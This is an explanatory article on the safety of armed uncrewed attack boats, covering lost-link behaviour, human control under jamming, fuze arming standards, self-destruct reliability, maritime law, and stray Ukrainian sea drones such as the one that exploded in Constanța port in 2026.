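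The software also has to identify the phase correctly, and speed alone is a poor guide. Two accidents with the MQ-9, a remotely piloted military drone, show this. In one, described by Air Force Special Operations Command, the drone lost contact with its control station during takeoff. Above 50 knots, the software continues a takeoff if it detects no signal from the station, but this drone was already veering left. It ran off the runway, hit a sign and burned.

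The other drone had just landed when it took off again by itself, with no working uplink. The US Air Force found that the uplink failed three seconds after touchdown, while the drone was still moving fast, which triggered its "high speed lost link logic". A boat doing 35 knots may likewise be in open sea or just off a pier, so when it loses contact its software should use the mission plan and its position as well as its speed.

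### When a Fire Scout didn't turn back

A programmed return can fail even when the phase is clear. On 2 August 2010, operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact with a Fire Scout about 75 minutes into a test flight. The software should have brought the aircraft back to base, but the aircraft veered north-west, according to FlightGlobal (2010). It flew 23 miles, into restricted airspace around Washington, and was about 40 miles from the city when the operators regained control.

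A Navy spokesman said the controllers recovered the helicopter about 20 minutes after losing contact, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, but Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC airspace* (2010) gives more than half an hour. The distance doesn't settle which figure is right, because flying 23 miles in 20 minutes requires only 69 miles per hour, an ordinary speed for a helicopter.

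The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on Aviation Week, adds that a command apparently arrived just as the helicopter was about to start its lost-link routine, which it then abandoned. If so, the routine could have worked in every test in which no command arrived at that moment.

The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours by then, but flying hours are weak evidence about a fault that depends on such a coincidence. If the fault occurred in one of every 100 lost links, for example, engineers would need about 300 trials of the lost-link routine for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

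The operators recovered the helicopter by switching to another ground control station, which restored the link. The Navy then grounded all six of its Fire Scouts, restricted how they could fly and modified the software. The helicopter had also transmitted a code to alert air traffic controllers that it had lost communications. An attack boat on a secret mission is unlikely to broadcast such a warning, and jamming may also block the link to a second control station.

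### Jamming and human control

In the Fire Scout case, no enemy was trying to cut the link. If a boat always stops when someone jams it, a defender can protect a naval base by leaving a jammer running. But if the boat becomes free to choose its own targets, its operator loses control just when interference makes mistakes most likely. If the two dozen boats off California had been armed and had followed this second rule, a commercial network failure would have freed them all to choose targets, even without an enemy jamming them.

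Developers are under pressure to build boats that keep operating when they lose contact. At a trade show in 2026, Andrew Loiselle, a retired rear admiral who advises Scientific Systems, argued that a product that can't work without communications is already out of date, because "everybody's jamming everything". The company conceived its Venom boat as a one-way attack vessel. In Daily Caller News Foundation's *The Latest Sign Killer Robots Are Destined To Rule The Waves* (2026), Loiselle also described a defensive use in which the Navy draws a boundary and the boats hit anything that enters. Under that rule, the boats would also hit a fishing boat that strayed in because its navigation had failed.

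Brian Fitzpatrick of BlackSea Technologies told the same outlet that its boats can continue after losing contact, depending on the mission. The reporter took this to include attacks, though Fitzpatrick didn't say so. He added that the company was not building killer robots. Both men are right that a boat needs to navigate without a link, but that is a much weaker claim than that it should attack without one.

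The US military's most specific guidance on lost contact is in a 2021 guide. In it, the Department of Defense says that a weapon with unexpected communications problems should not select and attack targets that a person hadn't already selected, and that earlier approvals should expire after a time that suits the mission. Directive 3000.09 no longer includes a separate rule for lost links.

The Pentagon official's 2026 assurance about a human in the loop and the White House's demand that year for "controllable" systems both leave open whether a decision made before the link failed is enough.

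Critics have mostly objected to autonomous attack in general. In Responsible Statecraft's *Are killer robot boats coming to save us?*, Peter Asaro of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots questioned whether autonomous boats could tell civilian ships from military ones. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, accepts remotely controlled weapons but objects to machines making life-or-death decisions. By his standard, a remotely controlled boat becomes unacceptable if it starts choosing targets when the link fails.

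Michael Klare, a peace studies scholar, worries about escalation, because officials who don't know what an enemy's uncrewed vessels are doing have to assume the worst. Jamming could add to that uncertainty, since it might leave both sides unsure what a boat will do next.

### Continuing only against a fixed target

A possible compromise is to let the boat continue without contact only if a person has already approved a fixed target. This fits the 2021 guidance and would prevent a defender from protecting a pier just by jamming the boat's communications. The person who approved the target has also seen it and its surroundings.

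"Fixed" has to mean the pier itself, not a ship tied up there. The approval also has to be recent. Suppose civilian vessels arrive at the pier at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one has arrived since the last observation is:

P = 1 − e^(−t/10)

where t is the time since that observation in hours. The chance is about 0.3% after two minutes, 10% after one hour and 45% after six. Losing contact during the last two minutes is therefore very different from losing it six hours away, even though the pier hasn't moved.

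The attack fence and the camera's veto still apply, so the boat should not attack if it has no trustworthy position or sees an unexpected vessel.

Even with these conditions, a ceasefire order sent after the link fails will not reach the boat. The commander has to accept that risk before launch, so the approval should expire within minutes of the last contact. With that limit, the compromise is reasonable for a military pier that someone has just observed and that has no civilians close by. A boat attacking a warship under way should still break off if it loses contact, though navies will most want an exception for these attacks.

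## Making the warhead safe

An attack boat that stops, drifts or turns for home after losing contact still has its explosive aboard. The warhead's fuze is the device that controls whether and when it explodes. The fuze has to prevent an explosion through months of storage and handling, then set off the warhead at the target. If the boat misses, there must also be a way to make the warhead harmless again.

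### Before the attack

A warhead contains a small amount of sensitive explosive, which starts the explosion, and a large main charge that is much harder to set off. The path between them is called the explosive train. In many fuzes, a solid barrier blocks this path until arming, so the main charge should not explode even if a fall sets off the sensitive explosive. Some newer fuzes have no barrier. They contain only explosives that are hard to set off, and they block the electrical energy that would fire them.

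A weapon should begin arming only once it has actually been launched. Redington (2024) explains in *Proving Fuze Safety*, a set of slides from the US Army's fuze division, that fuzes up to the First World War mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and that their warheads tended to go off unintentionally. Fuzes of the Second World War had to sense two independent physical conditions before arming. This is fairly easy in an artillery shell, because firing it produces violent acceleration and rapid spin, and dropping it can't produce both.

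If two safeguards each fail in one fuze in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in one fuze in a million. If seawater also leaks into one fuze in 100,000 and disables both safeguards, the combined failure rate rises to about 11 in a million, and improving either safeguard alone would hardly reduce it.

A boat is harder to fuze than a shell because it leaves harbour without the sharp acceleration of a gun launch. US practice requires the fuze to sense the physical environment itself, so a software signal that the mission has begun isn't a valid arming condition. *Fuze Safety Design Quiz*, a set of slides on the US fuze standard, rules out even launch acceleration reported to the fuze by a guidance computer. A launch order doesn't count either, since it is an event and not an environment. A boat's fuze could sense sustained movement through the water, but a sea trial or a long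 tow also produces that.

Arming should also wait until the weapon is too far from its launcher for an early explosion to hurt the people there. Engineers call this safe separation, and it protects only the attacker's side. On a voyage of 200 nautical miles at 35 knots, a boat that armed itself one mile after launch would carry an armed warhead past other ships for 5.7 hours, compared with less than three and a half minutes if it armed itself two miles from the target.

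Late arming has drawbacks. The boat needs reliable position data, and an arming mechanism that has sat in salt air for weeks may not move. Fire or gunfire may also set off an unarmed warhead. Even so, late arming protects bystanders so well that it should be the default in busy water, with the attack fence blocking arming everywhere else.

### The failure rates in MIL-STD-1316

The US military's safety standard for fuzes is MIL-STD-1316. *MIL-STD-1316E*, the previous revision, limits how often a fuze may arm or explode too early, and Redington lists the same limits in slides that cite the current revision F:

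| Period | Maximum rate of early arming | Maximum rate of early explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before the weapon leaves its launch tube, if it has one | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From then, or from the start of arming if there is no tube, until safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

Revision F dates from 2017, and *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023) confirmed that it was still valid. Work on revision G has started, according to *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026), a briefing by the Army office that leads American work on fuze standards.

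Engineers rely largely on calculation to show that a design meets these limits, since nobody can test millions of fuzes. Redington warns that the calculation is only as good as the assumptions behind it, and that most unexpected failures involve human factors.

The limits apply only until safe separation, or until friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection, so they don't cover a fisherman who finds the boat the next day. Two other rules in *MIL-STD-1316E* give him some protection. The design must help disposal teams make the fuze safe, even if it has a self-destruct feature. An electrically fired fuze must also drain its firing energy within 30 minutes of a fuze failure or of the end of its arming life, the period for which it is meant to stay armed. That is short enough to be useful, because a boat in a one-knot current drifts only half a nautical mile in that time. But if the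 designers of a patrolling boat choose an arming life of several days, the 30 minutes start only after those days have passed.

### Do the limits cover attack boats?

*MIL-STD-1316E*, the US fuze safety standard, appears to cover American attack boats. It excludes nuclear weapons, hand grenades, flares from hand-held devices, pyrotechnic countermeasures and hand-placed explosives, but not attack boats. It also requires a safety board to review both new designs and new uses of existing ones, so a builder who takes a proven fuze from a bomb still needs a review.

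Rapid procurement doesn't remove this requirement. Ostar-Exel and Picinic report that a Pentagon memo of July 2025 gives the weapons boards 30 days to respond to requests to arm small aerial drones. The deadline doesn't waive the requirement, and it doesn't apply to boats.

It is less clear how well a standard written mainly for shells, bombs and missiles suits a boat that may return. Ostar-Exel and Picinic list a new guideline, JOTP-057, for remotely controlled fuzes that troops can recover safely, but they describe it as guidance for lethal aerial drones. NATO was due to ratify a related standard, STANAG 4809, in September 2026. The two officials were still discussing how to handle demand for interchangeable explosive payloads that fit many kinds of uncrewed vehicle.

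Broader guidance exists but is weaker. SAE, an engineering standards body, considers its guidelines for armed uncrewed systems equally applicable on and under the sea, although they come from experience with crewed aircraft. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide is for uncrewed systems of every kind, but a programme can depart from it if it documents the reasons and the responsible authority accepts the risk.

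None of this binds Ukraine, Iran or an armed group that fits explosives to a speedboat. A workshop supplying an ongoing war may have no safety board to consult. Even for the American strike on Bandar Abbas, CENTCOM's brief account gives no information about the fuzes or who reviewed them.

### Three ways to end the danger

A warhead that misses its target can stop being dangerous through self-destruction (it explodes automatically), self-neutralisation (a mechanism makes it unable to explode) or self-deactivation (an essential part, such as a battery, runs out).

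| Method | Danger to bystanders | Risk of capture | Danger to disposal teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction | High if anyone is nearby when it explodes | Low if it works | Little if it works, but very high if it fails, because the explosion may only be late |
| Self-neutralisation | Low once it has worked, although the hull can still ram something | High, because the boat is intact | Moderate, because the explosive remains and the team must check that the mechanism worked |
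| Self-deactivation | Continues until the part runs out | High | High before the part runs out, moderate afterwards |

Navies have good reason to favour self-destruction because it keeps the boat's software and radios from the enemy. But a simple timer detonates the warhead wherever the boat has drifted, perhaps on a beach. Self-destruction is defensible where someone has just confirmed that the water is empty. Self-neutralisation is the better default near a port or a shipping lane, even though an enemy might recover the boat.

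Self-deactivation is slow but makes a good backup, because a battery runs down without any mechanism having to move. It works only if nothing recharges the battery. A boat whose engine or solar panels recharge the fuze's power supply could stay dangerous for as long as it floats.

### Disarming a weapon that may be needed again

A shell can't come back after it is fired, so its fuze doesn't need to return to the safe position. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a study of an Israeli artillery bomblet, describes a fuze that locks once armed. Disposal teams can push the arming slide back by hand on some simpler bomblets, but they can't do this on an armed M85.

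An attack boat may need to disarm itself during a mission, when an operator suspends the attack or orders a recall. If the fuze is reversible, the boat can wait, return to its handlers or attack later. Commanders will probably order a recall more readily if it doesn't mean losing the boat.

The drawback is that people have to approach a warhead that was recently armed. The operator's screen may show "safe" when the mechanism is stuck halfway. As a hypothetical example, if disarming fails once in 200 attempts and a navy recalls 400 armed boats a year, two boats a year will return still armed, on average.

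A fuze that can be re-armed creates a risk if the boat is lost, because a fault or whoever finds the boat could re-arm it. Permanent neutralisation removes that risk but makes the weapon useless until someone replaces the fuze. A boat could do both, disarming reversibly when communications first fail and permanently neutralising its warhead once its permission to attack has expired and it has failed to reach a recovery point.

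### What the law requires after a miss

The main treaty on this subject is Hague Convention VIII of 1907, which governments adopted after the heavy use of sea mines in the Russo-Japanese War. According to the text published by the U.S. State Department, it forbids torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target. It also forbids unanchored automatic contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose. The rules do not specify a mechanism or an acceptable failure rate.

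According to the abstract of *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal article on the treaty's history, the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 but has influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through consistent practice. One obstacle is that the treaty applies only if every country in the war has joined it. The official American copy of the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) doesn't list Russia among the signatories.

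Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1996, has numerical limits, but for land mines. Of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, no more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. A backup self-deactivation feature must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If self-destruction only just meets its limit, the backup may fail in just 1% of the remaining mines:

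0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

The protocol excludes anti-ship mines at sea, so it doesn't govern sea drones. Thirty days would also be far too long for a drifting boat, which can reach another country's coast in one day. But the protocol's combination of two mechanisms, each with a deadline and a numerical standard, is a better model for a safety requirement than the word "harmless" alone.

Lawyers disagree about whether an explosive boat is a torpedo, a mine or neither. Like a torpedo, it propels itself to a ship and destroys itself on arrival. An American officer sank the Confederate ship Albemarle in 1864 with "spar-mounted torpedoes", explosives on a long pole (Nasu and Letts, 2020, *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*), so "torpedo" once covered a charge that a small boat carried to its target. If the torpedo rule applies today, the boat's warhead must become harmless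 after a miss. But a boat can circle and try again, and the treaty doesn't define when such a weapon has finally missed.

*From technology to law*, an article on the legal status of sea drones, favours comparing them to mines. It finds the torpedo comparison less useful because the legal line between torpedoes and mines is blurry. The mine comparison is strongest for a stalled boat, which endangers ships much as a loose mine does if it drifts with a live contact fuze. Under the mine treaty, its warhead would have to become harmless within an hour of the operator losing control. The counter-argument is that the treaty covers only mines that somebody "laid" and that explode automatically on contact, so it may not cover a boat whose operator triggers the warhead. It is also unclear whether a navy has lost control of a boat that is out of contact but still following its programmed route.

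A government could also argue that the boat is a ship. *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* (Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand treat uncrewed craft as ships in at least some situations. The US Navy's legal handbook allows remotely crewed warships, and Hague VIII contains no rule about making a warship harmless. But the 2025 Newport Manual, a guide to the law of naval warfare, classes the remotely controlled, expendable explosive boats of the Russia-Ukraine war as weapons. *From technology to law* reaches a similar conclusion because it interprets the treaty definition of a warship as requiring a crew aboard.

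Nasu and Letts take no side, because they think the answer depends on how states classify these systems and whether others agree. The Newport Manual's view seems more convincing for a one-way attack vessel, which does the job of a munition. A cautious navy can meet both Hague rules before the legal question is settled by making the warhead harmless after the attack fails or an hour after control ends, whichever comes first.

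### How self-destruct devices performed in Lebanon

A navy that relies on self-destruction also needs to know how often it works. The best public evidence comes from the M85, a bomblet of about 300 grams. An artillery shell scatters 49 of them, and each should explode on landing. If one doesn't, a self-destruct device should set it off about 15 seconds after the device starts.

Israel Military Industries, which manufactured the M85 bomblet, claimed that fewer than 1% became duds, Ynetnews reported. British commanders who used the M85 in Iraq in 2003 assumed a dud rate of 0.74%. In a Norwegian test in 2006, 104 of 9,408 bomblets failed, or 1.11%.

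King and colleagues then looked at what the weapon had left behind in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war. They confirmed 19 strike sites and analysed six in detail, and a clearance team searched four of the six on and below the surface. Israel had not released its firing records, so the researchers worked out the number of shells from empty casings and other debris, multiplied by 49, and compared the total with the number of duds. The evidence was good enough for a firm figure at three sites:

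| Site | Bomblets from shells that opened normally | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Together that is 42 duds from 392 bomblets, or about 11%. A 1% failure rate would have left about four.

The sample is small, and one of the three figures comes from a single shell. The authorities also recorded a site only if somebody found duds there, which could exaggerate the rate, but not nearly enough to explain 11%. At a true failure rate of 1%, about 61% of shells would leave no duds, and the rest would show an average rate of about 2.6%. The researchers left out shells that had failed to open properly, which lowered their figures. At CBU 601 Alpha this excluded 43 duds. Later slides by Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance charity that co-produced the study, quote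 its research partner, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. The Establishment accepted that the true rate might be higher or lower but found little support for a figure as low as 1%.

The Norwegian test provided surprisingly little evidence about the self-destruct device. The bomblets fell on hard gravel, which suits the main fuze, so only 35 of the devices had to work. Twenty-six did, a success rate of 74%. Without the devices, the failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%, so they eliminated only a fifth of the duds.

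The self-destruct devices eliminated so few duds because most failed bomblets had never finished arming, and the devices worked only after arming. Each device also shared a detonator with the main fuze, so one bad detonator disabled both. In Lebanon, about half the duds from shells that had opened normally were fully armed, so both systems had failed.

Some defenders of cluster munitions counted only "hazardous" duds, which gave the M85 a rate of 0.06%. Norwegian researchers tested whether unarmed duds were harmless by tumbling them in concrete mixers to imitate rough handling. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *"Dangerous dud rate" is misleading*, 19.4% of the unarmed M85s exploded. Disposal teams therefore shouldn't assume that an unarmed dud is safe.

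The Swiss army rejected the criticism of its own M85s. In DefenceTalk's *Partial ban on cluster bombs draws fire*, Colonel Prasenjit Chaudhuri said they met "the highest reliability requirements" and that only 2% failed. Switzerland had added features to make its munitions more reliable, according to The Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*. King and colleagues replied that small design changes would not affect most causes of failure. Norwegian People's Aid notes that the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions did not exempt bomblets with self-destruct devices.

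The argument resumed when Lithuania left that treaty. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) cites Lithuania's withdrawal notice and disputes claims that newer safety and self-destruct mechanisms have largely solved the problem. The charity campaigns against cluster munitions, so it isn't neutral, but the manufacturer's figures are no more neutral and rest on less evidence from combat.

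Norwegian People's Aid argues that the small size of bomblets forces compromises in their design. A boat has room for larger and better separated parts, so the Lebanese figures are not an estimate for sea drones. But it is still dangerous on a boat to make a backup depend on the system it is supposed to back up. For example, if the self-destruct timer runs on the main battery, flooding can stop the engine and the timer together and leave an intact warhead adrift.

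## Armed sea drones that went astray in 2025 and 2026

On 5 June 2026, self-destruct timers set off the warheads of four Ukrainian sea drones that had lost contact with their operators. Three were at sea, and the fourth was in the Romanian port of Constanța, next to a sea-rescue station and across the water from a terminal for liquid cargo. Nobody was hurt. This is the best-documented case of an armed boat going astray, but the published accounts conflict on several basic facts, and none explains how much the boats' own software was doing.

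### Four boats lost near Sevastopol

Romania's defence ministry published the fullest account on 3 July, after Ukraine answered 14 questions from the minister. According to Agerpres' *MApN* (2026), Ukrainian forces lost contact with four Sargan-3000 boats on the afternoon of 4 June, near Sevastopol and about 250 km from the Romanian coast. The boats had been heading for the eastern Black Sea. Without a link, Ukraine could not steer them or cancel their programmed explosions. Ukraine thought Russian electronic warfare was the most likely cause of the lost contact. Russia's embassy in Romania called any attempt to link the boat to Moscow groundless (Butun, 2026, *Ukraine claims drone ended up near Romanian coast after Russian jamming*).

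At 06:20 the next morning, Romania's maritime coordination centre reported a floating object near Berth 78. At 09:54 the Ukrainian navy told the Romanian navy that it had lost four boats, and said when they were due to explode. The boat in the port exploded at 10:27 (10:28 according to the government's statement that day) and damaged a vessel and a building.

A coast guard crew saw the second explosion outside the port at about 11:00. The last two boats exploded about 145 km east of Constanța, President Nicușor Dan said in Romania Insider's *Maritime drone explodes in Romania's Constanța Port, no injuries reported* (2026). The time of those two explosions is less certain. The ministry says the coast guard received merchant ships' reports of them at about 13:00. In the earlier government timeline, published in Libertatea's *Ucraina a răspuns la întrebările României despre explozia dronei la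 Constanța* (2026), a merchant ship reported two explosions at 10:45. If the 10:45 report time is right, all four boats exploded within about half an hour, as one would expect if their timers had similar settings. Militarnyi's *Surface Drone Explodes in Romania’s Port of Constanța* (2026) also mentions reports that a disposal team had found a pre-set timer on the boat in the port.

The self-destruct devices therefore worked all four times. This is little evidence of their reliability, since devices that worked only half the time would still have a 1 in 16 chance of working all four times. The cases do show that a self-destruct device can endanger a port even when it works perfectly.

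### Could the boat have drifted to Constanța?

Officials in both countries said the boat had drifted to Romania. The published figures make that very unlikely.

If "afternoon" means between noon and 18:00, the boat had between 12 hours 20 minutes and 18 hours 20 minutes to reach Berth 78. The longest possible time gives the lowest average speed:

250 km ÷ 18.3 hours ≈ 13.6 km/h ≈ 7.4 knots

With contact lost at 18:00, the minimum speed rises to about 11 knots. The true figure is probably higher, because 250 km is the straight-line distance from Sevastopol to the nearest Romanian shore, and Constanța is farther away.

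The main current in the Black Sea runs west past Crimea and then south along Romania, so drift in that direction is plausible. But with a one-knot current and another 0.6 knots from the wind, a boat with its engine off would cover only about 54 km in 18 hours 20 minutes, and would need three and a half days to cover 250 km. If the reported time and place are right, drifting alone can't explain the journey, so the engine probably ran for much of the night. Neither government has confirmed this inference, which is based on the published figures.

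The two boats that exploded far out at sea are weaker evidence of the same thing. They started at least 250 km from Constanța and ended up 145 km from it, so they had moved at least 105 km. Even if they had been adrift since noon, they would have averaged at least 2.5 knots, which is fast for a drifting hull.

The boat's path inside the port also suggests that it was under power, since the Black Sea has almost no tide that could have carried it in. The berth is about three nautical miles inside the harbour entrance, and the boat had to pass through a gap 60 feet wide to reach it, according to The Maritime Executive's *Mystery Surrounds Drone Explosion in Port of Constanta* (2026). It came to rest tangled in a floating pollution barrier. Інше ТВ's *У Румунії після детонації українського морського дрона задумались, а чи готова Констанца* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the outlet Defence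 Express, describes a route of more than 6.5 km through the port with several turns, and does not rule out that interference with the boat's navigation caused the turns.

The same report says Ukraine lost control at about 06:00, 20 minutes before the sighting. If so, Ukrainian operators would have been steering an armed boat inside Romanian waters, because even at 35 knots it would have covered less than 12 nautical miles in that time. Ukraine's later answers contradict this and are more plausible.

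Nobody has explained why a boat bound for the eastern Black Sea went west. It may have had a steering fault, or it may have been making a programmed return with a false position, since Ukraine's ports are also west of Sevastopol.

### What type of boat, and how much warning?

The ministry called the boat a Sargan-3000, a name that came from Ukraine and is probably right. But *Explosion of Ukrainian naval drone in Romania’s Constanța port triggers fresh tensions* (Ernst, 2026) called it a Sea Baby, and military sources told the broadcaster Digi24 that it was a Magura V5. The type affects how far away people need to stay. Romania's acting defence minister, Radu Miruță, said that such a boat can carry up to 300 kg of explosive, but newer Sea Babies reportedly carry up to 2,000 kg. The distance at which a blast wave stays dangerous grows roughly with the cube root of the charge, so the larger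 charge would need nearly twice the clearance. Neither government has published how much explosive was aboard.

The accounts of Ukraine's warning conflict more seriously. On the day of the explosion, the Romanian government said that its defence ministry had contacted Ukraine after the boat was found in the port, and that Ukraine had then confirmed the loss. A spokesperson for Ukraine's foreign ministry said that the navy had warned Romania in advance. Kostina and Mazurenko's *Romanian authorities say Ukraine lost control of four maritime drones* reports both versions, and both can be true if "in advance" means before the explosion but after the boat was found. The Ukrainian navy's statement, in Ukrinform's *Ukraine confirms naval drone reached Romania due to enemy EWs measures*, mentions only one lost boat and gives no time for the warning.

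Ernst also cites the Romanian government as saying that confirmation came at around 06:20, which would have given the emergency crews four hours. The best-supported time is about 10:00, which Miruță gave on 5 June and which is close to the 09:54 in his ministry's later account.

BTA's *Romania, Ukraine Discuss Protocol to Prevent Drone Incidents* reports a warning of only 10 to 15 minutes. This may be a misunderstanding, because Miruță, as quoted by Libertatea, gave those figures as the time it took to clear the area. The explosion came 33 minutes after 09:54.

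It is still unclear when the crews left. The ministry says they withdrew straight after the 09:54 warning. In its 5 June statement, the government linked the urgent evacuation to a self-destruct signal at about 10:25, three minutes before the blast. If the second account is right, luck played a large part in preventing casualties.

### Lefkada, Türkiye and the open sea

On 7 May 2026, Greek fishermen found a five-metre boat in a sea cave on the island of Lefkada. Its engine was reportedly running, and was still on when they brought the boat to a public marina, according to The Maritime Executive. Greek authorities identified it as a Ukrainian Magura V3, but the defence minister, Nikos Dendias, would attribute it only to a "foreign state" (Martin, 2026, *Greek minister says mystery drone from a 'foreign state'*). He also said it was recovered outside Greek territorial waters, which is hard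 to reconcile with its discovery in a cave on a Greek island.

Sources also disagree about whether the boat carried explosives. A retired coast guard admiral said it had carried a charge and armed detonators, and a military source told AFP there were explosives aboard. The Maritime Executive reports that the disposal experts who dismantled the boat found detonators but no explosives. A maritime security source suggested to Reuters that the boat had gone off course after a signal failure or had been part of a larger shipment.

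An AEGIR-W surface drone, made by the American company Sierra Nevada Corporation, came ashore at Ünye, on Türkiye's Black Sea coast, on 20 March 2026. Navy specialists found that it was still operational and carried a warhead. Yaylali (2026) reports that the AEGIR-W can run fully autonomously or under an operator's control. It is not known which mode it was using on its last mission, or who launched it. It was the fifth stray surface drone found on Turkish shores since September 2025, and the earlier ones all belonged to the Magura family.

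In August 2026, residents near Karasu, also in Türkiye, found what police called an underwater drone. It had no explosives, according to Fakti.bg's *Sea drone without explosives washes up near Turkish Black Sea town*.

Other sea drones were found adrift offshore. In December 2025, Romanian navy divers destroyed a drifting Sea Baby drone, according to the Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *A maritime drone has been neutralized in the Black Sea*. On 20 August 2026, a merchant ship reported a small armed sea drone adrift near a gas platform (Ion, 2026, *Cum explică Radu Miruță informațiile contradictorii despre drona de lângă Neptun Deep*).

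| Date | Place and type | Warhead | Apparent cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | Turkish coast, four Magura-type boats | Not stated | Unknown | Came ashore |
| 3 December 2025 | 36 nautical miles east of Constanța, Sea Baby | Not stated | Unknown | Navy divers blew it up |
| 20 March 2026 | Ünye, AEGIR-W | Live | Unknown | Authorities towed it out and blew it up |
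| 7 May 2026 | Lefkada, probably Magura V3 | Disputed | Unknown, possibly signal failure | Disposal experts dismantled it |
| 5 June 2026 | Constanța port, probably Sargan-3000 | Live, on a timer | Lost contact, probably from jamming | Exploded at the berth, no casualties |
| 5 June 2026 | Off Constanța and 145 km east, three more of the same | Live, on timers | Same | Exploded at sea |
| August 2026 | Karasu, underwater drone | None | Unknown | Police sent it for destruction |
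| 20 August 2026 | 80 nautical miles east of Constanța, small unidentified boat | Explosive aboard | Unknown | Fighter aircraft hit it, then a disposal team finished it |

### Why these cases give no failure rate

The table lists 13 craft, but nobody has published how many navies sent out in the same period, so the share that went astray is unknown. With hypothetical totals of 500 and 5,000, it would be about one in 40 and one in 400 respectively. The 13 cases are therefore consistent with either a poor weapon or a fairly dependable one.

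The count of strays is also unreliable. It omits boats that sank or blew up unseen. Tescan (2026) reports in *Radu Miruță confirmă alte cinci incidente cu drone pe mare* that Miruță spoke in July of five more incidents involving drone remains at sea, some with explosives. Some of these may have been aerial drones. The four boat losses on 4 June probably had a single cause, so counting them as independent failures would be misleading.

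Ukrainian-made boats had been washing up in Türkiye for months when Ukraine called the Constanța incident "isolated". That description is hard to accept unless it refers only to explosions in foreign ports.

### Romania's two requests

After the explosion, Romania asked for the boats to be programmed so that a lost boat blows itself up before reaching Romanian waters and its self-destruct device cannot go off inside them. Romania's foreign minister, Oana Țoiu, presented both changes as parts of one protocol under discussion with Ukraine, according to Romania Insider's *Romania in talks with Ukraine to prevent further drone-related incidents*.

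The details of the first request kept changing. In June, Miruță proposed a distance of 12 nautical miles. Kyiv Independent's *Romania wants Ukrainian naval drones to self-detonate when nearing its territorial waters* measures this from the edge of territorial waters, which are themselves 12 miles wide, so the boat would explode 24 miles offshore. Știrile ProTV's *Ce i-a cerut România Ucrainei după drona maritimă care a explodat* measures it from the coast, so the boat would explode 12 miles offshore. In early July the ministry asked for a "safe area" instead. By 13 July, Miruță was suggesting that a boat explode after entering Romanian waters, once it had checked that no critical infrastructure was nearby (Moldovan, 2026, *Radu Miruță*). An onboard processor would work out the boat's position without the operator's help, according to Кравцев, in *Румунія звернулася з жорсткою вимогою до Києва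 через війну*. That version contradicts the second request.

Each request can fail in several ways:

| Problem | Explode before reaching Romanian waters | Never self-destruct inside them |
|---|---|---|
| False position | The boat crosses the line without exploding, or explodes somewhere else | The timer goes off in a port because the software places the boat offshore |
| Ship nearby | The boat explodes beside it | The timer can't harm the ship, but a collision still could |
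| Dead battery | No explosion, and the boat drifts in with its explosive | Safe only if the device can't fire without power and permission from the navigation computer |

A false position is harder to handle under the first request, because there is no good default. A boat that doesn't know where it is must either explode, perhaps next to a tanker, or carry on towards the coast. Under the second request, the obvious default is to block the self-destruct device whenever the position is in doubt. This works against jamming and clumsy spoofing, but not against a false position that the software accepts.

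The ban on exploding inside Romanian waters also protects nearby ships better. Merchant ships bound for Constanța have to cross any line drawn around the port, and a drone's stored map can include fixed sites such as an oil terminal but not passing fishing boats. However, the request as reported covers only self-destruction. A drone under power could still ram a ship, and its ordinary fuze might then set off the warhead.

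If the drone's battery dies, the outcome depends on how the designers wired the device. If the device needs a continuous signal from the navigation computer before it can fire, losing power makes it safe. If it has its own battery and fires unless the computer stops it, the timer may keep running after the computer loses power and set off the device in port.

Overall, the second request is better, provided that the boat also permanently disables its warhead. An intact boat would still need a disposal team, but the risk of capture matters little here because the boat would end up with a friendly neighbour.

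Neither request would have covered the boats found 36 and 80 nautical miles offshore, which were beyond both proposed lines. The boat found at 80 nautical miles was close to a gas platform.

### Warning the neighbours

Ukraine warned Romania about 16 to 22 hours after losing contact with the boats. A prompt warning would have given Romania at least 12 hours to look for them before one turned up at a berth.

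An early call also makes the search far easier. A boat moving at 7.4 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 170 square nautical miles an hour after the last contact. After 16 hours, the circle covers about 44,000 square nautical miles, roughly a third of the Black Sea.

A navy has some reason to stay silent, since a warning reveals that an operation is under way and roughly where. A private line between two navies reduces that risk. Romania and Ukraine had one by the end of June, so warnings did not have to pass through a long chain of decision-makers, President Dan said in BlackSeaNews' *Румунія та Україна налагодили прямий канал зв’язку після вибуху морського дрона*. In August, Miruță said that the Ukrainian navy had a contact who always answered and that the two sides could check events "almost in real time", according to Digi24's *Radu Miruță*.

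Romania used the channel on 20 August. A merchant ship reported the drifting boat at about 06:28, and Romania asked Ukraine about it at 07:36. Ukraine replied a little later that the boat was not its own, and repeated this after seeing pictures, according to Gândul's *Miruță explică de ce a știut în primele secunde*. This shows that Ukraine answers when Romania asks, but there is no public example yet of the harder case, in which Ukraine calls first, before anyone has found the boat.

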